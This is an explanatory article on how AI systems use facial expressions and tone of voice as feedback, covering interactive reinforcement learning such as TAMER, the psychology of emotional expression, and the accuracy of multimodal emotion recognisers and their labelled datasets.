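# Learning from Facial Expression and Tone of Voice: How AI Systems Misread Human Reactions and What Follows

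## What does it mean for a machine to learn from a face or a voice?

Some AI systems treat a person's facial expression or tone of voice as evidence about their own performance, and adjust their behaviour accordingly. The idea draws on affective computing, which builds machines that detect and respond to emotion, and on interactive reinforcement learning, which trains machines on people's responses to the machines' actions.

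Suppose a tutoring robot is teaching a ten-year-old to add fractions, and she frowns halfway through the step about common denominators. The explanation may have confused her, she may be following it and concentrating, or someone behind her may have scraped a chair. The robot's software has to decide whether the frown is about the explanation, and whether to explain the step this way again.

A frown is an *affective cue*, a sign that an observer takes as evidence of what a person feels. Affective cues are one kind of *social signal*, which is any behaviour that informs others about a person's attitude or state, including gaze, nods and posture.

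### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from the consequences of its actions. At each moment the agent is in some *state*, such as when the child is on exercise three and has made two mistakes. It takes an *action*, such as repeating the explanation, drawing a diagram or moving on, and then receives a *reward*, which is a number. The rule it uses to choose an action in each state is its *policy*, and training changes the policy to make the total reward over time as large as possible. Designers usually give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its original value.

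A programmer can write down the reward for a game. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a simulated car must rock back and forth between two steep hills to gain enough speed to reach the top. The agent gets −1 for every time step until it arrives, so the fastest climb earns the highest total. Nobody has a similar formula for how good a fractions lesson is. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that for many real problems, defining a valid reward is as hard as solving the problem. The usual solution is to get the reward from people.

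### Explicit and implicit feedback

*Explicit feedback* is a judgement that a person gives a system on purpose, such as a button press, a star rating, or a choice between two answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for fine-tuning language models, usually uses choices between pairs of answers. *Implicit feedback* is information about a person's judgement that a system draws from reactions the person did not mean as instruction. For example, people scowl at robot vacuum cleaners without expecting the machines to learn from it.

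Feedback is explicit when the person intends to give it and implicit when they don't, whatever the channel. A trainer whom the experimenter has told to smile at good moves is giving explicit feedback with her face. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) observe in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* that several early experiments on learning from expressions worked this way. They told their own participants only that the recordings of their reactions were for research. Some researchers also use the term "implicit feedback" loosely, applying it to the silence of a trainer who could have pressed a button and didn't.

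Designers want implicit feedback because explicit feedback takes attention and people tend to stop giving it. Fatigue is one reason, and Metz and colleagues list exhaustion among the factors that affect a person's feedback. People also stop when they think more training won't help. In Knox and Stone's *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), people pressed two keys to train a program to play Tetris, and most stopped by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could get it to play any better. The program receives no key presses whether a trainer is tired, is satisfied or has given up, so it cannot distinguish between these cases.

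*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an experiment in which Knox and colleagues tried to keep trainers giving feedback by making an agent behave worse whenever the feedback declined. The trainers did give more feedback, but the agent performed worse.

People react with their faces and voices without being prompted, whether or not a machine is learning from them, so Cui and colleagues argue that using these reactions adds no burden. They concede that a reaction typically carries less information than a deliberate judgement over the same stretch of time, and may be harder to interpret. The burden they mean is effort, and pointing a camera at a child for a whole lesson has other drawbacks.

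### From the event to the changed behaviour

Many things must go right between the robot's explanation and anything it learns from the frown. Metz and colleagues trace a path from the person to a measurement, then to a model of the reward, and then to the policy. Splitting the human end of that path into smaller steps gives a chain of seven links.

| Link | In the lesson | What can fail |
|---|---|---|
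| Event | The robot explains common denominators | The child is reacting to something else, or to an earlier step |
| Judgement | She finds the explanation confusing | Her judgement is mistaken: a good explanation of a hard idea can feel bad |
| Outward display | She frowns | She hides what she thinks, or frowns for another reason, such as concentration |
| Sensor | A camera records her face | Her hand covers her mouth, or the light is poor |
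| Recogniser | Software labels the frown "negative" | The label is wrong |
| Reward | The label becomes −1 | The number attaches to the wrong action, or penalises a useful moment of confusion |
| Changed behaviour | The robot explains the step this way less often | The change carries over to children whom the old explanation suited |

The difficulties that Cui and colleagues list arise at different points in this chain. A smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, and because the ambiguity is in the display itself, no camera can resolve it. Many spontaneous expressions involve small muscle movements that last under half a second, and recognisers trained on acted, exaggerated faces can miss them. People react after a variable delay, or before the event if they see it coming. In an ordinary room, they may also be reacting to something other than the robot.

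Better recognition software therefore solves only part of the problem. Even if a recogniser identified the child's irritation correctly every time, it would still detect irritation when the scraping chair was the cause, and the robot would still mark down its explanation.

### TAMER: predicting the trainer's verdict

The Tetris experiment came from the paper that introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). Much of the later work on learning from faces builds on TAMER.

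Knox and Stone reasoned that a person who watches an agent make a move already considers where it will lead, so her feedback takes the move's future consequences into account. Their agent uses the trainer's key presses to build a model, written Ĥ(s, a), that estimates the feedback she would give to action a in state s. It then takes the action with the highest estimate, without adding up future rewards. The more obvious approach would be to treat the key presses as points in a game and have the agent collect as many as it can over time.

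At each time step the agent does the following:

1. It checks whether any feedback has come in since the previous step. If none has, it leaves the model alone, because the trainer may have looked away or finished.
2. If there is feedback, it subtracts the feedback it had predicted from the feedback it got. The difference is the error.
3. It shifts the model by a small fraction of that error.
4. It predicts the feedback for every action now open to it, and takes the best.

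In this scheme, the tutoring robot keeps a separate estimate for each way of teaching. It predicts 0.4 for repeating the explanation slowly and 0.3 for drawing a diagram, so it repeats the explanation. The child frowns, and the recogniser passes on −1. The error is −1.4. If the robot corrects by a fifth of the error each time, its estimate for repeating drops by 0.28, to 0.12, and next time it draws the diagram. That is sensible if the explanation caused the frown. If the child was frowning at a noise from the chair, the robot may have dropped its better method. It also won't try repeating again until the estimate for the diagram falls below 0.12, so until then it gathers no evidence that could correct the mistake.

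Knox and Stone found that always taking the top-rated action worked well enough in their tests, since a good trainer keeps marking down a bad action until another is rated higher. That reasoning depends on the agent receiving the trainer's feedback accurately. Nothing else in the system would catch an error, because they withheld the game's score from the agent to give the trainer full control.

As the survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) explains, the method also assumes that the trainer has an ideal policy in mind and that her feedback roughly matches the long-run value of taking an action and then following that policy. If so, the same action should get the same feedback however well the agent is performing overall. But Knox and Stone themselves suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, and chose a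 model that could keep adjusting. The survey also describes alternative models in which feedback depends on the agent's current policy.

A machine that learns from human reactions has to work out which action each reaction refers to. In Tetris the agent acted less than once a second, slowly enough for a trainer to judge each move. In Mountain Car it acted about every 150 milliseconds, faster than anyone can respond. Knox and Stone dealt with this by spreading the credit from each key press over several recent steps, in proportion to the probability that the trainer meant each one. For Mountain Car they assumed that the press referred to some moment between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, all equally likely, so a step that lay wholly inside that window received 0.15/0.4, or 37.5 per cent, of the credit. They gave no credit to anything more recent than 0.2 seconds, reasoning that people cannot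 respond faster. This is reasonable for a key press but less so for a facial expression, since a person who sees a crash coming may wince before it happens.

The method worked quickly when people gave feedback by pressing keys. Nine people trained Tetris agents and nineteen trained Mountain Car agents, and at least a quarter of each group could not program. By the third game, the Tetris agents were clearing about 66 lines, while the best other method in the comparison was clearing five. Some of the other methods cleared far more lines after thousands of games, one of them more than 586,000, so the advantage of human feedback was speed. In Mountain Car, the results depended heavily on the trainer. Agents with the five best trainers consistently beat the self-taught programs, while those with the five worst did somewhat less well than the self-taught program that Knox and Stone had tuned for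 longer runs. Results varied this much between trainers even though the feedback came from two unambiguous keys and no one had to interpret an expression.

TAMER needs only a number, which any source of approval and disapproval can supply. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* extended the method to trainers' facial expressions. TAMER has also influenced systems other than robots with cameras. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) lists Deep TAMER and COACH among the algorithms that use similar feedback, and reports that many RLHF systems have incorporated such methods.

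### A cue as reward and a cue as input

So far, the cue has served as a reward, which makes a lasting change to the policy. A system can also use a cue as input, the way it uses the words of a question. The robot registers the frown and asks "Shall I go over that again?" without changing its policy. If it has misread the frown, it has asked one unnecessary question, and the child can say no. But a mistaken reward continues to affect later lessons, including those with other children.

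Commercial voice assistants offer the clearest examples of cues as input. Google sells developers access to its Gemini models for live spoken conversation, and its *Live API capabilities guide* describes a feature called affective dialog, which adapts Gemini's style of response to the expression and tone of the audio it receives. Developers switch the feature on in a session's settings. According to *Configure Gemini capabilities*, only a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash requires this step, and the instructions do not apply to the newer Gemini 3.8 Live. Google plans to withdraw the 2.5 version on 13 December 2026, according to its *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API*.

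It is harder to establish how well such features read tone. In *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*, their March 2026 announcement of an intermediate model, Wu and Ding (2026) wrote that the model was better than its predecessor at picking up pitch and pace, and at adjusting to a user's frustration or confusion. They gave benchmark scores for carrying out multi-step tasks and following complex instructions, but none for these improvements.

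OpenAI's recent voice models respond to a different set of signals. *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes a model that listens while it speaks and decides many times a second whether to talk, wait or interrupt. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) mentions pauses, interruptions and changes of pace. The model uses these social signals to judge whose turn it is to talk, which is a more modest inference than one about what the user feels.

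How a developer builds a voice system determines whether a speaker's tone can affect it. The original ChatGPT Voice used three models in sequence. One turned speech into text, another wrote a reply, and a third read the reply aloud. OpenAI acknowledges that information could get lost between them. A sigh that isn't in the transcript can't affect the reply. ChatGPT still offers a Standard mode that transcribes speech before it answers.

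A cue that starts as input can later become training material. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice* states that the company does not train on audio clips unless the user chooses to share them, but may train on the transcripts if the user has left on a general setting for improving the models. If that setting is on and the user has not shared audio, an irritated tone can affect the next reply but is not used in training, while the irritated words may be. Clips that users share include their tone, and OpenAI's staff may review those clips to find places where ChatGPT misheard or misinterpreted something. Even then, the tone need not become a reward. A reviewer who corrects a misheard sentence is giving explicit feedback, and the user's annoyance only helped the reviewer find the error.

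## How much do faces and voices reveal about what a person feels?

A system that counts a smile as a reward, or slows down when a voice sounds tense, relies on faces and voices being good evidence of what people feel. Psychologists have studied this question for a century, and machine learning has not settled it, according to Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026). Almost everyone agrees that people smile more when they are happy, but psychologists disagree about how much more and what smiles are for.

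### Three theories of expression

As *From seeing to showing* recounts, the psychologist Paul Ekman argued from his cross-cultural research that people everywhere can recognise the expressions of six basic emotions: happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. In *basic emotion theory*, each of these has a prototype, a core set of facial movements, and real expressions vary around it. The prototype for anger combines lowered brows, wide eyes and tight lips. Supporters of the theory attribute an angry person's smile to something separate from the anger, such as good manners or an effort to hide it.

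Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, doubts that each emotion has a prototypical expression. In her *constructionist* account, the brain puts together each episode of emotion from bodily sensations, past experience and the situation, so the word "anger" covers a varied set of events. An angry person may scowl, laugh or stare, depending on what is useful at the time. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) explains that researchers who hold this view treat the variation as a meaningful part of the expression.

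Alan Fridlund and Carlos Crivelli regard expressions as tools for influencing other people. In their *behavioural ecology* view, people smile to encourage someone to carry on and scowl to warn them to stop, and they can do either while feeling almost anything. Northeastern Global News reports that in 2020 a Canon subsidiary set the doors of its Beijing office to open when someone grinned. An employee there may grin to get inside, whatever their mood.

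In two studies, Crivelli and colleagues looked for the Duchenne smile in judo fighters who had just won a match. This smile raises the cheeks as well as the corners of the lips and is often taken as the sign of real happiness. According to Barrett and colleagues, only 8 of 55 winners produced one in the first study, all during a social interaction, and 25 of 119 did in the second. Engagement with the audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

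Research on monkeys adds some support. Nautilus' *Why Is That Monkey Giving Me a Dirty Look?* (2026) describes brain recordings from macaques in which the circuits for voluntary movement also controlled facial expressions, with activity building up before the face moved. The researchers concluded that the animals prepare their faces for social encounters. But a deliberate display can still be sincere, as when a monkey chooses to threaten a rival because it is angry.

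If Ekman is right, better cameras and a good model of politeness should eventually let a machine infer feelings from faces. If Barrett is right, the machine also needs information about the situation, and if Fridlund and Crivelli are right, it needs information about whom a smile was meant for.

### How researchers measure the link

*Reliability* is how often a feeling produces its display. If someone scowls in 35 of 100 angry moments, the scowl has a reliability of 35 per cent. *Specificity* is how rarely the display appears without that feeling, which researchers measure here as the share of non-angry moments without a scowl. A man who scowls all day has perfect reliability but zero specificity, so his scowl is no evidence that he is angry.

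Using a scale they adapted from earlier work, Barrett and colleagues count rates of 70 to 90 per cent as strong evidence for the usual pairing of face and emotion, 40 to 69 per cent as moderate, 20 to 39 per cent as weak, and anything below 20 per cent as no support.

In a typical experiment, researchers show people a film clip or photograph chosen to evoke an emotion, record their faces, and ask them what they felt. Trained coders then describe each face in *action units*, which are single facial movements such as raising the inner eyebrow. The coders record these movements without interpreting them.

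A person's feelings are much harder to measure than their face. No bodily measurement identifies anger, since a person's skin conductance can rise, fall or stay the same during it. Researchers mostly rely on what participants report, or assume that a film chosen to cause an emotion did cause it. Some of the mismatch between faces and feelings may therefore come from inaccurate reports, or from sad films that did not make people sad. This is a reason to treat the low figures that follow as rough.

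### The same numbers, two conclusions

Barrett and colleagues drew on a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier results, that covered 76 studies and 4,487 people. On average, people made the predicted face in 22 per cent of emotional episodes. The figure ranged from 11 to 35 per cent depending on the emotion. The average correlation between the strength of the expression and the measure of the emotion was .31, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They rated this reliability as weak. They could give no overall figure for specificity, because most studies do not report how often a face appears without its emotion.

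Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, reported similar figures. The average co-occurrence of an emotion and its predicted expression was .13 when they counted only complete expressions, and .23 when they included partial ones. The correlation between the intensity of the emotion and that of the expression was .30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted facial expressions.

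A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), drew the opposite conclusion from these data. It put the association at up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and above 76 per cent of the pooled effects previously reported in personality and social psychology. It also argued that Durán and Fernández-Dols had left out some relevant work, including studies that compare the same person at different moments, and that including those studies would make the association larger.

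Both sides can be right, because they are answering different questions. A correlation of .30 is large for social psychology, and it would be hard to explain if facial expressions and feelings were unrelated. But it accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation. If both measures follow a bell curve, someone whose expression is stronger than average is also feeling more of the emotion than average about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The correlation is useful evidence for a theory, but too weak to justify a judgement about one face. *Faking It Isn't Making It*, which cites both camps, describes the link as above chance but weak and variable.

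The objection about studies of the same person matters a good deal for machines, because a system that has observed one user for months can compare her expression with her usual one. An average across strangers may understate what such a system could learn from her face.

### Can politeness explain the gap?

Supporters of basic emotion theory can answer that adults hide and fake their expressions, which would lower the figures even if the prototypes were real. Studies of babies can test this explanation, because babies cannot mask their feelings on purpose.

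Barrett and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers restrained one-year-olds' arms to make them angry. The babies made the anger face only 24 per cent of the time, while 54 per cent of them made the surprise face. When a masked stranger approached, 13 per cent made the fear face and 37 per cent the joy face. This counts against politeness as the whole explanation, but babies' reactions are also hard to interpret. Opening the mouth raises an infant's eyebrows, so some of the surprise faces may have been only a physical effect of that movement. One-year-olds also can't tell researchers whether having their arms held was annoying or just odd.

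Barrett and colleagues found that adults match the predicted facial configurations more reliably when they pose an emotion than when they express it spontaneously. People seem to share beliefs about what anger looks like without looking that way when they are angry. Even professional actors depart from the predicted configurations. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, researchers analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios and found moderate reliability and specificity for only three of 13 emotion categories: fear, happiness and surprise. In *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople*, participants showed the target emotions clearly when they worked from photographs, but only happiness and surprise when they worked from scenarios.

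Newer research has studied situations closer to ordinary life. *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences* describes conversations in which the speaker felt anger, joy or sadness. The emotions speakers reported differed sharply between the conditions, as the researchers intended, but the anger and sadness on their faces did not differ significantly. They showed about as much joy in the angry conversations as in the joyful ones.

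The angry speakers' smiles would also have misled a system that detected only *valence*, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is. Perhaps the speakers were smiling to keep the conversation friendly, as Fridlund and Crivelli would expect. Designers might fall back on valence because a reward needs only that, so the system could ignore the difference between anger and fear. Even Barrett and colleagues think that infants' faces communicate valence and arousal better than they communicate specific emotions.

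The prototypes may also be rare in daily life. In November 2026, KU News' *Babies rarely see exaggerated facial expressions used in emotion research* reported an analysis of monthly, hour-long home recordings of infants aged 6 to 17 months. Katie Hoemann, Jeffrey Girard and their co-authors looked for exact matches to the prototypes. The most common, the happy face, was present for only 12 per cent of the time that a baby could see a full face. The recordings do not show what the adults felt, so they cannot be used to judge reliability. They do suggest that software built to spot complete prototypes would detect nothing most of the time.

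### Evidence for shared patterns

*Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen and Keltner, 2020) is the largest study on the other side. Cowen, Keltner and colleagues at Google used neural networks to search 6 million videos from 144 countries for 16 types of facial expression and thousands of contexts, such as weddings and sporting competitions. Each type of expression went with a particular set of contexts, and these associations were 70 per cent preserved across 12 regions of the world. In a university release by Yasmin Anwar, Keltner said this supports Darwin's theory that emotional expression is universal.

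It is strong evidence that facial expressions are not arbitrary. But nobody asked the people in the videos how they felt, and the 70 per cent measures how similar the regions were, not how often a face reveals a feeling. Wedding guests smile in both Lagos and Lima, but they may be happy, greeting relatives or aware of the camera, and the smile is consistent with all three theories.

*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* addresses the question more directly because it includes reports of feeling. The researchers showed people 2,185 videos chosen to evoke emotion and gathered 45,231 reactions, most of them from North America, Europe and Japan. The participants' reports varied along 21 dimensions of emotion, and their facial movements predicted at least 12 of them, despite what the researchers call "massive individual differences". So faces contain more information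 than a search for six prototypes would find, but the individual differences remain a problem for any machine interpreting a person's face for the first time.

*Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (Brooks, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found still more dimensions, 28 in all, in a study of 5,833 people in six countries. Participants imitated faces from photographs and rated what each expression conveyed. The result concerns what people *take* faces to mean, so an observer and a recogniser could agree about a face and both be wrong about what the person feels.

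### Differences between cultures

Facial expressions vary across cultures in ways that could mislead an AI system. People in the United States and Europe briefly raise their eyebrows to greet friends, but adults in Japan consider this impolite, and in Samoa it can mean "yes". Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea see the wide-eyed, gasping face that Ekman's theory assigns to fear as a threat, according to work by Crivelli and Fridlund that Barrett and colleagues cite. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* found that many facial movements represented similar experiences in Japan and the Western countries but differed in intensity, so one fixed threshold for a "real" smile would not suit everyone.

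The evidence that facial expressions are universal is weaker than the claim's fame suggests. Barrett and colleagues found no study that systematically measured spontaneous facial expressions during emotional events in a small, remote society. The closest was Ekman's work with the Fore people of Papua New Guinea, but he asked people to show the face they would make in various stories. American students watched videotapes of nine of them and chose the intended emotion from six options. They were right 73 per cent of the time for happiness and 51 per cent for anger, but only 18 per cent for fear, close to the 17 per cent expected from guessing.

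### The voice

Much of the research on emotional voices uses actors, so there is less evidence on how tone relates to what a speaker actually feels. People tend to speak louder and at a higher pitch when they are excited, whether from delight or rage. So a loud voice is a better sign of how worked up someone is than of whether they are pleased.

Barrett said that tones of voice, like facial movements, have "relational meaning" and no inherent emotional meaning, in a magazine report summarised in The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows*. Her opponents agree with her that neither facial movements nor vocal cues correspond one-to-one with emotional experiences. Keltner, who works in the basic emotion tradition, wrote this with Daniel Cordaro in 2017.

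People easily combine what they see in a face with what they hear in a voice. Discover Magazine's *The Brain May Use a Common Neural Code to Read Emotion* describes an experiment in which 24 people had their brains scanned while they watched and listened to actors performing happiness, sadness, disgust and fear. An algorithm trained on brain responses to the faces could identify the same emotions from responses to the voices in three brain areas, and vice versa. People apparently process a sad voice and a sad face in partly the same way. Because the actors were performing, the experiment cannot show whether a person who sounds sad is sad.

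### What one scowl is worth

To infer anger from a scowl, a machine needs an estimate of how likely the person is to be angry when scowling. Reliability is how likely the person is to scowl when angry. Calculating the first probability from the second with Bayes' rule also requires knowing how often the person is angry and how often they scowl when not angry.

For the reliability of scowling, Barrett gave a figure of about 25 per cent in a statement from the Waisman Center (2019). Pocket's *facial expressions do not reveal emotions* puts it at about 35 per cent for people in urban cultures, counting partial scowls. Take the higher figure and, purely for illustration, suppose that someone is angry 10 per cent of the time and scowls in 10 per cent of other moments. In 1,000 moments, the person is angry in 100 and scowls in 35 of those. In the remaining 900 the person scowls 90 times. That makes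 125 scowls, of which 35 come from anger:

P(anger | scowl) = (0.10 × 0.35) / (0.10 × 0.35 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.28

The scowl raises the probability of anger from 10 to 28 per cent, so guessing anger would still be wrong 72 per cent of the time. A face without a scowl is even less informative, since it lowers the probability only to about 7 per cent.

Changing the assumptions one at a time shows which of them matter. All the figures below are illustrative except the 35 per cent.

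| Case | Time spent angry | Scowls when angry | Scowls when not angry | Chance that a scowl means anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 35% | 10% | 28% |
| A quarrel over a refund | 50% | 35% | 10% | 78% |
| A hard problem in fractions | 10% | 35% | 30% | 11% |
| Someone who always scowls when angry | 10% | 100% | 10% | 53% |
| Someone who rarely scowls otherwise | 10% | 35% | 2% | 66% |

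Across the rows, the same scowl gives a probability of anger ranging from 11 to 78 per cent, depending only on context. During a quarrel, anger is already common before the scowl is taken into account. When children are working on fractions, they scowl because they are concentrating, so the scowl hardly distinguishes an angry child from a busy one. A system using only the scowl and the starting figures would estimate 28 per cent in both cases, which is far too low for the quarrel and too high for the fractions.

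The bottom two rows show the value of specificity. Perfect reliability would raise the starting figure to 53 per cent, while cutting the stray scowls from 10 to 2 per cent would raise it to 66. Yet most published studies leave out specificity. The calculation also assumes that the software never mistakes another expression for a scowl, but real recognisers make errors.

### Feeling bad and thinking badly of the assistant

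The tutoring robot could recognise the child's irritation and still miss that a scraping chair had caused it. A voice assistant can make the same mistake. Suppose a woman asks one for news of her home town, and it finds the right story and clearly reads out that a flood has wrecked her old school. She is pleased with the assistant, but her voice sounds sad because of the flood. If the system treats a sad voice as negative feedback, it penalises a good answer.

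To tell from a person's feeling how they judge a particular thing, an observer has to work out what the feeling is about. People often do this easily. *Interactions between faces and visual context in emotion perception* gives the example of a parent who looks happily at Brussels sprouts. A child may follow the parent's gaze and infer that the parent likes them. An assistant in a loudspeaker cannot see where the user is looking. A laptop camera would not necessarily help, because the user looks at the same screen whether they are reacting to bad news or to the quality of the assistant's answer.

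This extra step lowers the odds again in the scowl calculation. If half of the person's angry moments concern the assistant, and those moments are no more likely than the others to produce a scowl, then a scowl means anger *with the assistant* only 14 per cent of the time. A person can also judge an answer without feeling much, as when someone asks when the next train leaves, hears the right time and walks off satisfied but with a blank face.

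In Fridlund and Crivelli's theory, people use their faces to influence an audience. If that is right, a scowl aimed at the assistant would be a demand that it do something differently, and so might be better evidence of how the user judges its work than of what the user feels. This holds only if the user treats the assistant as an audience. The winning judo fighters smiled mainly when engaging with people, and a user with a friend in the room may be scowling for the friend's benefit.

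## How well do machines recognise emotion from face, voice and words together?

Suppose the robot in the fractions lesson sets the child another exercise, and she says "Great, another one" in a flat voice, with a small smile. Her words are cheerful but her voice is not, and the smile could fit either. A system that uses only one channel, or *modality*, will miss the mismatch, whereas a *multimodal* recogniser combines several.

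Recognisers do very well on recordings of actors reading emotional sentences, where one recent model scored 91 per cent. On recordings closer to ordinary speech, they often get between a third and two-thirds right. An answer usually counts as right if it matches the judgement of strangers who watched or listened to the clip.

### From a clip to a label

The software first turns each modality into *features*, which are lists of numbers that a later stage can work with.

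To analyse the face, the system finds the child's head in each frame and crops the picture to it. Some programs then estimate the strength of each action unit, perhaps 0.4 for raised lip corners and 0 for raised cheeks. Others use a neural network trained on many images to summarise the picture in several hundred numbers. These numbers have no names, so nobody can easily check what they describe.

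Face-reading tools can give different results for the same face. The Brighter Side of News' *New webcam-based AI system reads and responds to human facial expressions* describes a doctoral project at Tallinn University that used a webcam to record 60 people reacting to videos. Most of them said their reactions felt natural, but three analysis tools did not agree on a single emotion for the recordings.

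Older systems measured the voice's pitch, energy (roughly, loudness) and speaking rate. The child's flat tone would appear as pitch that hardly changes. Newer systems use networks that learn their own features from large collections of speech. These learned features have largely replaced the older measurements, according to Jing and Laban (2026) in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*. Learned features can also carry information about the words and the speaker, so a "voice-only" system may be using more than tone.

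For the words, speech recognition produces a transcript and a language model converts it into numbers that represent its meaning.

### Combining the channels

In *late fusion*, a separate recogniser estimates the emotion from each modality, and the system then combines the estimates. If the estimated chance that the child is pleased is 80 per cent from the words, 50 per cent from the face and 20 per cent from the voice, the average is 50 per cent. Three estimates of 50 per cent would give the same average, so the system can no longer distinguish conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence.

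*Early fusion* combines the features from face, voice and words before a single model predicts the emotion. The model can learn that cheerful words with a flat pitch often mean sarcasm, but only if it is trained on enough examples of that combination. If the camera is covered, part of the model's input is missing.

*Attention-based fusion* weights each part of the input separately for each clip. Ideally, the face gets less weight when a hand covers the child's mouth. Some systems combine these methods. *Multimodal transformer augmented fusion for speech emotion recognition* (2023) describes one that joined speech and text at both the feature stage and the verdict stage. The system improved accuracy overall, but for frustration and neutral speech it did about as well as a system with only one of the two.

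The output can be a category such as "happy", a position on a scale of valence, or a free description such as "she sounds resigned, though her words are positive". A description can express the mismatch between voice and words, which a single category can't. But a system that learns from rewards needs a number, so its designer has to convert the description into one and may lose the mismatch.

### How a multimodal language model does it

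Many newer recognisers are language models with extra parts for pictures and sound. *Multimodal Emotion Recognition with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. An *encoder* for each modality turns the raw signal into features, and an *adapter* converts them into the form the language model uses for words. The model then writes its answer one piece at a time, choosing the most probable next piece given the clip, the question and what it has written so far.

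Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need Multimodal Emotion Language Models Larger Than 1B Parameters?*, built a small example called Light-MER. It processes a clip as follows:

1. One network encodes the cropped face in each frame, and another encodes the sound.
2. The system averages each stream over time, giving one summary of the face, u_face, and one of the voice, u_voice.
3. It calculates two weights from the pair of summaries and adds them together as β_face · u_face + β_voice · u_voice.
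4. The language model receives this blend along with separate face and voice summaries, the transcript and a written question.
5. It writes a sentence naming one or more emotions.

Step 2 can dilute short expressions. A wince that lasts 0.4 seconds makes up only 8 per cent of the average over a five-second clip. The separate summaries in step 4 can compensate for this, because the system learns to give some moments more weight when it calculates those summaries.

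Light-MER learned from a much larger model and is small enough to run on a robot. It uses about 2.5 gigabytes of memory and takes half a second to give a short answer.

General-purpose models can attempt the same task *zero-shot* (without examples or special training). Zhang and colleagues report that these models often do worse at emotion than at other multimodal tasks. In *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three openly available models a choice of five emotions, so guessing would score 20 per cent. The models scored 49 to 64 per cent on photographs of faces but only 27 to 37 per cent on podcast speech.

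Zhao and colleagues also looked inside the models for units that were active more often for one emotion than for the others. When they switched off the half a per cent of units in Gemma 4 most closely tied to an emotion in faces, average accuracy on that emotion fell from 60 to 35 per cent, while accuracy on the other emotions rose slightly. Units found using voices also affected the recognition of emotion in faces, and vice versa. The models therefore use some of the same components to process an angry face and an angry voice, much as the brain-scan experiment with actors suggested people's brains do.

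### Whose answer counts as correct?

Researchers score a recogniser against a *ground truth*, the answer they treat as correct. In three widely used datasets, observers supply this answer.

| Dataset | Recordings | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | Pairs of actors in conversation | Six labellers |
| MELD | Scenes from the television series *Friends* | Labellers who knew the rest of the dialogue |
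| MSP-Podcast | Unscripted speech from podcasts | At least five online workers per clip |

MSP-Podcast is the most natural of the three and by far the largest. *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (Busso, Lotfian and colleagues, 2025) describes ten years of work on the dataset, which now contains more than 400 hours of audio. According to *More Similar than Dissimilar* (2025), 12,913 people labelled the training clips in an earlier release. IEMOCAP had only six labellers, and a recogniser trained on their labels would learn any habits they shared as if they were facts about emotion.

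The labels in all three datasets record the emotion other people perceived in a clip. Annotators label a bored podcaster who sounds lively as happy, and a recogniser that outputs "happy" is scored as correct. In MELD, it isn't clear what else could count as the correct label, since an actor playing an angry character may not feel angry. Some collections of acted speech instead use the emotion the performer was supposed to show.

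Self-reports come closer to what a person felt, but they are harder to collect. A system that learns from reactions needs a different kind of label, one that records what the person thought of its last action, and none of the three datasets contains this.

### What disagreement does to a score

Observers often disagree, and most datasets settle the matter by a vote. Suppose that 60 per cent of all listeners would call a clip angry and 40 per cent would call it sad. The researchers ask five listeners and take the majority answer. The chance that at least three of the five say "angry" is

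P = 10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ ≈ 0.68

On clips like this one, a recogniser that always gave the majority view of the whole population would score only 68 per cent, because the panel's majority would differ by chance from the population's on the other 32 per cent. A randomly chosen listener would match the panel's answer 54 per cent of the time. If the population split 80 to 20 instead, the recogniser would score 94 per cent and the listener 77. A recogniser that scores 60 per cent can therefore do better than a typical person on ambiguous clips and much worse on clear ones.

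Some tests leave out the hard cases. *MATER* (2025) describes an entry in a public challenge that used MSP-Podcast, with 3,200 test clips spread evenly over eight emotions. The task excluded clips on which the labellers had not agreed. But a classroom robot can't exclude remarks that labellers would disagree about, such as a child saying "Great, another one."

Chou (2024), in *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition*, argues that researchers should keep every clip and every vote. If two labellers hear anger, two hear sadness and one hears no particular emotion, a voting rule has no winner and discards the clip. Chou's "all-inclusive rule" keeps it as 40 per cent anger, 40 per cent sadness and 20 per cent neutral. In tests on four English databases, recognisers trained this way did better than those trained on majority labels. This suggests that minority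 votes contain information about the speech, since pure noise would not have helped. *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025) takes a similar approach, training on the spread of the labellers' answers.

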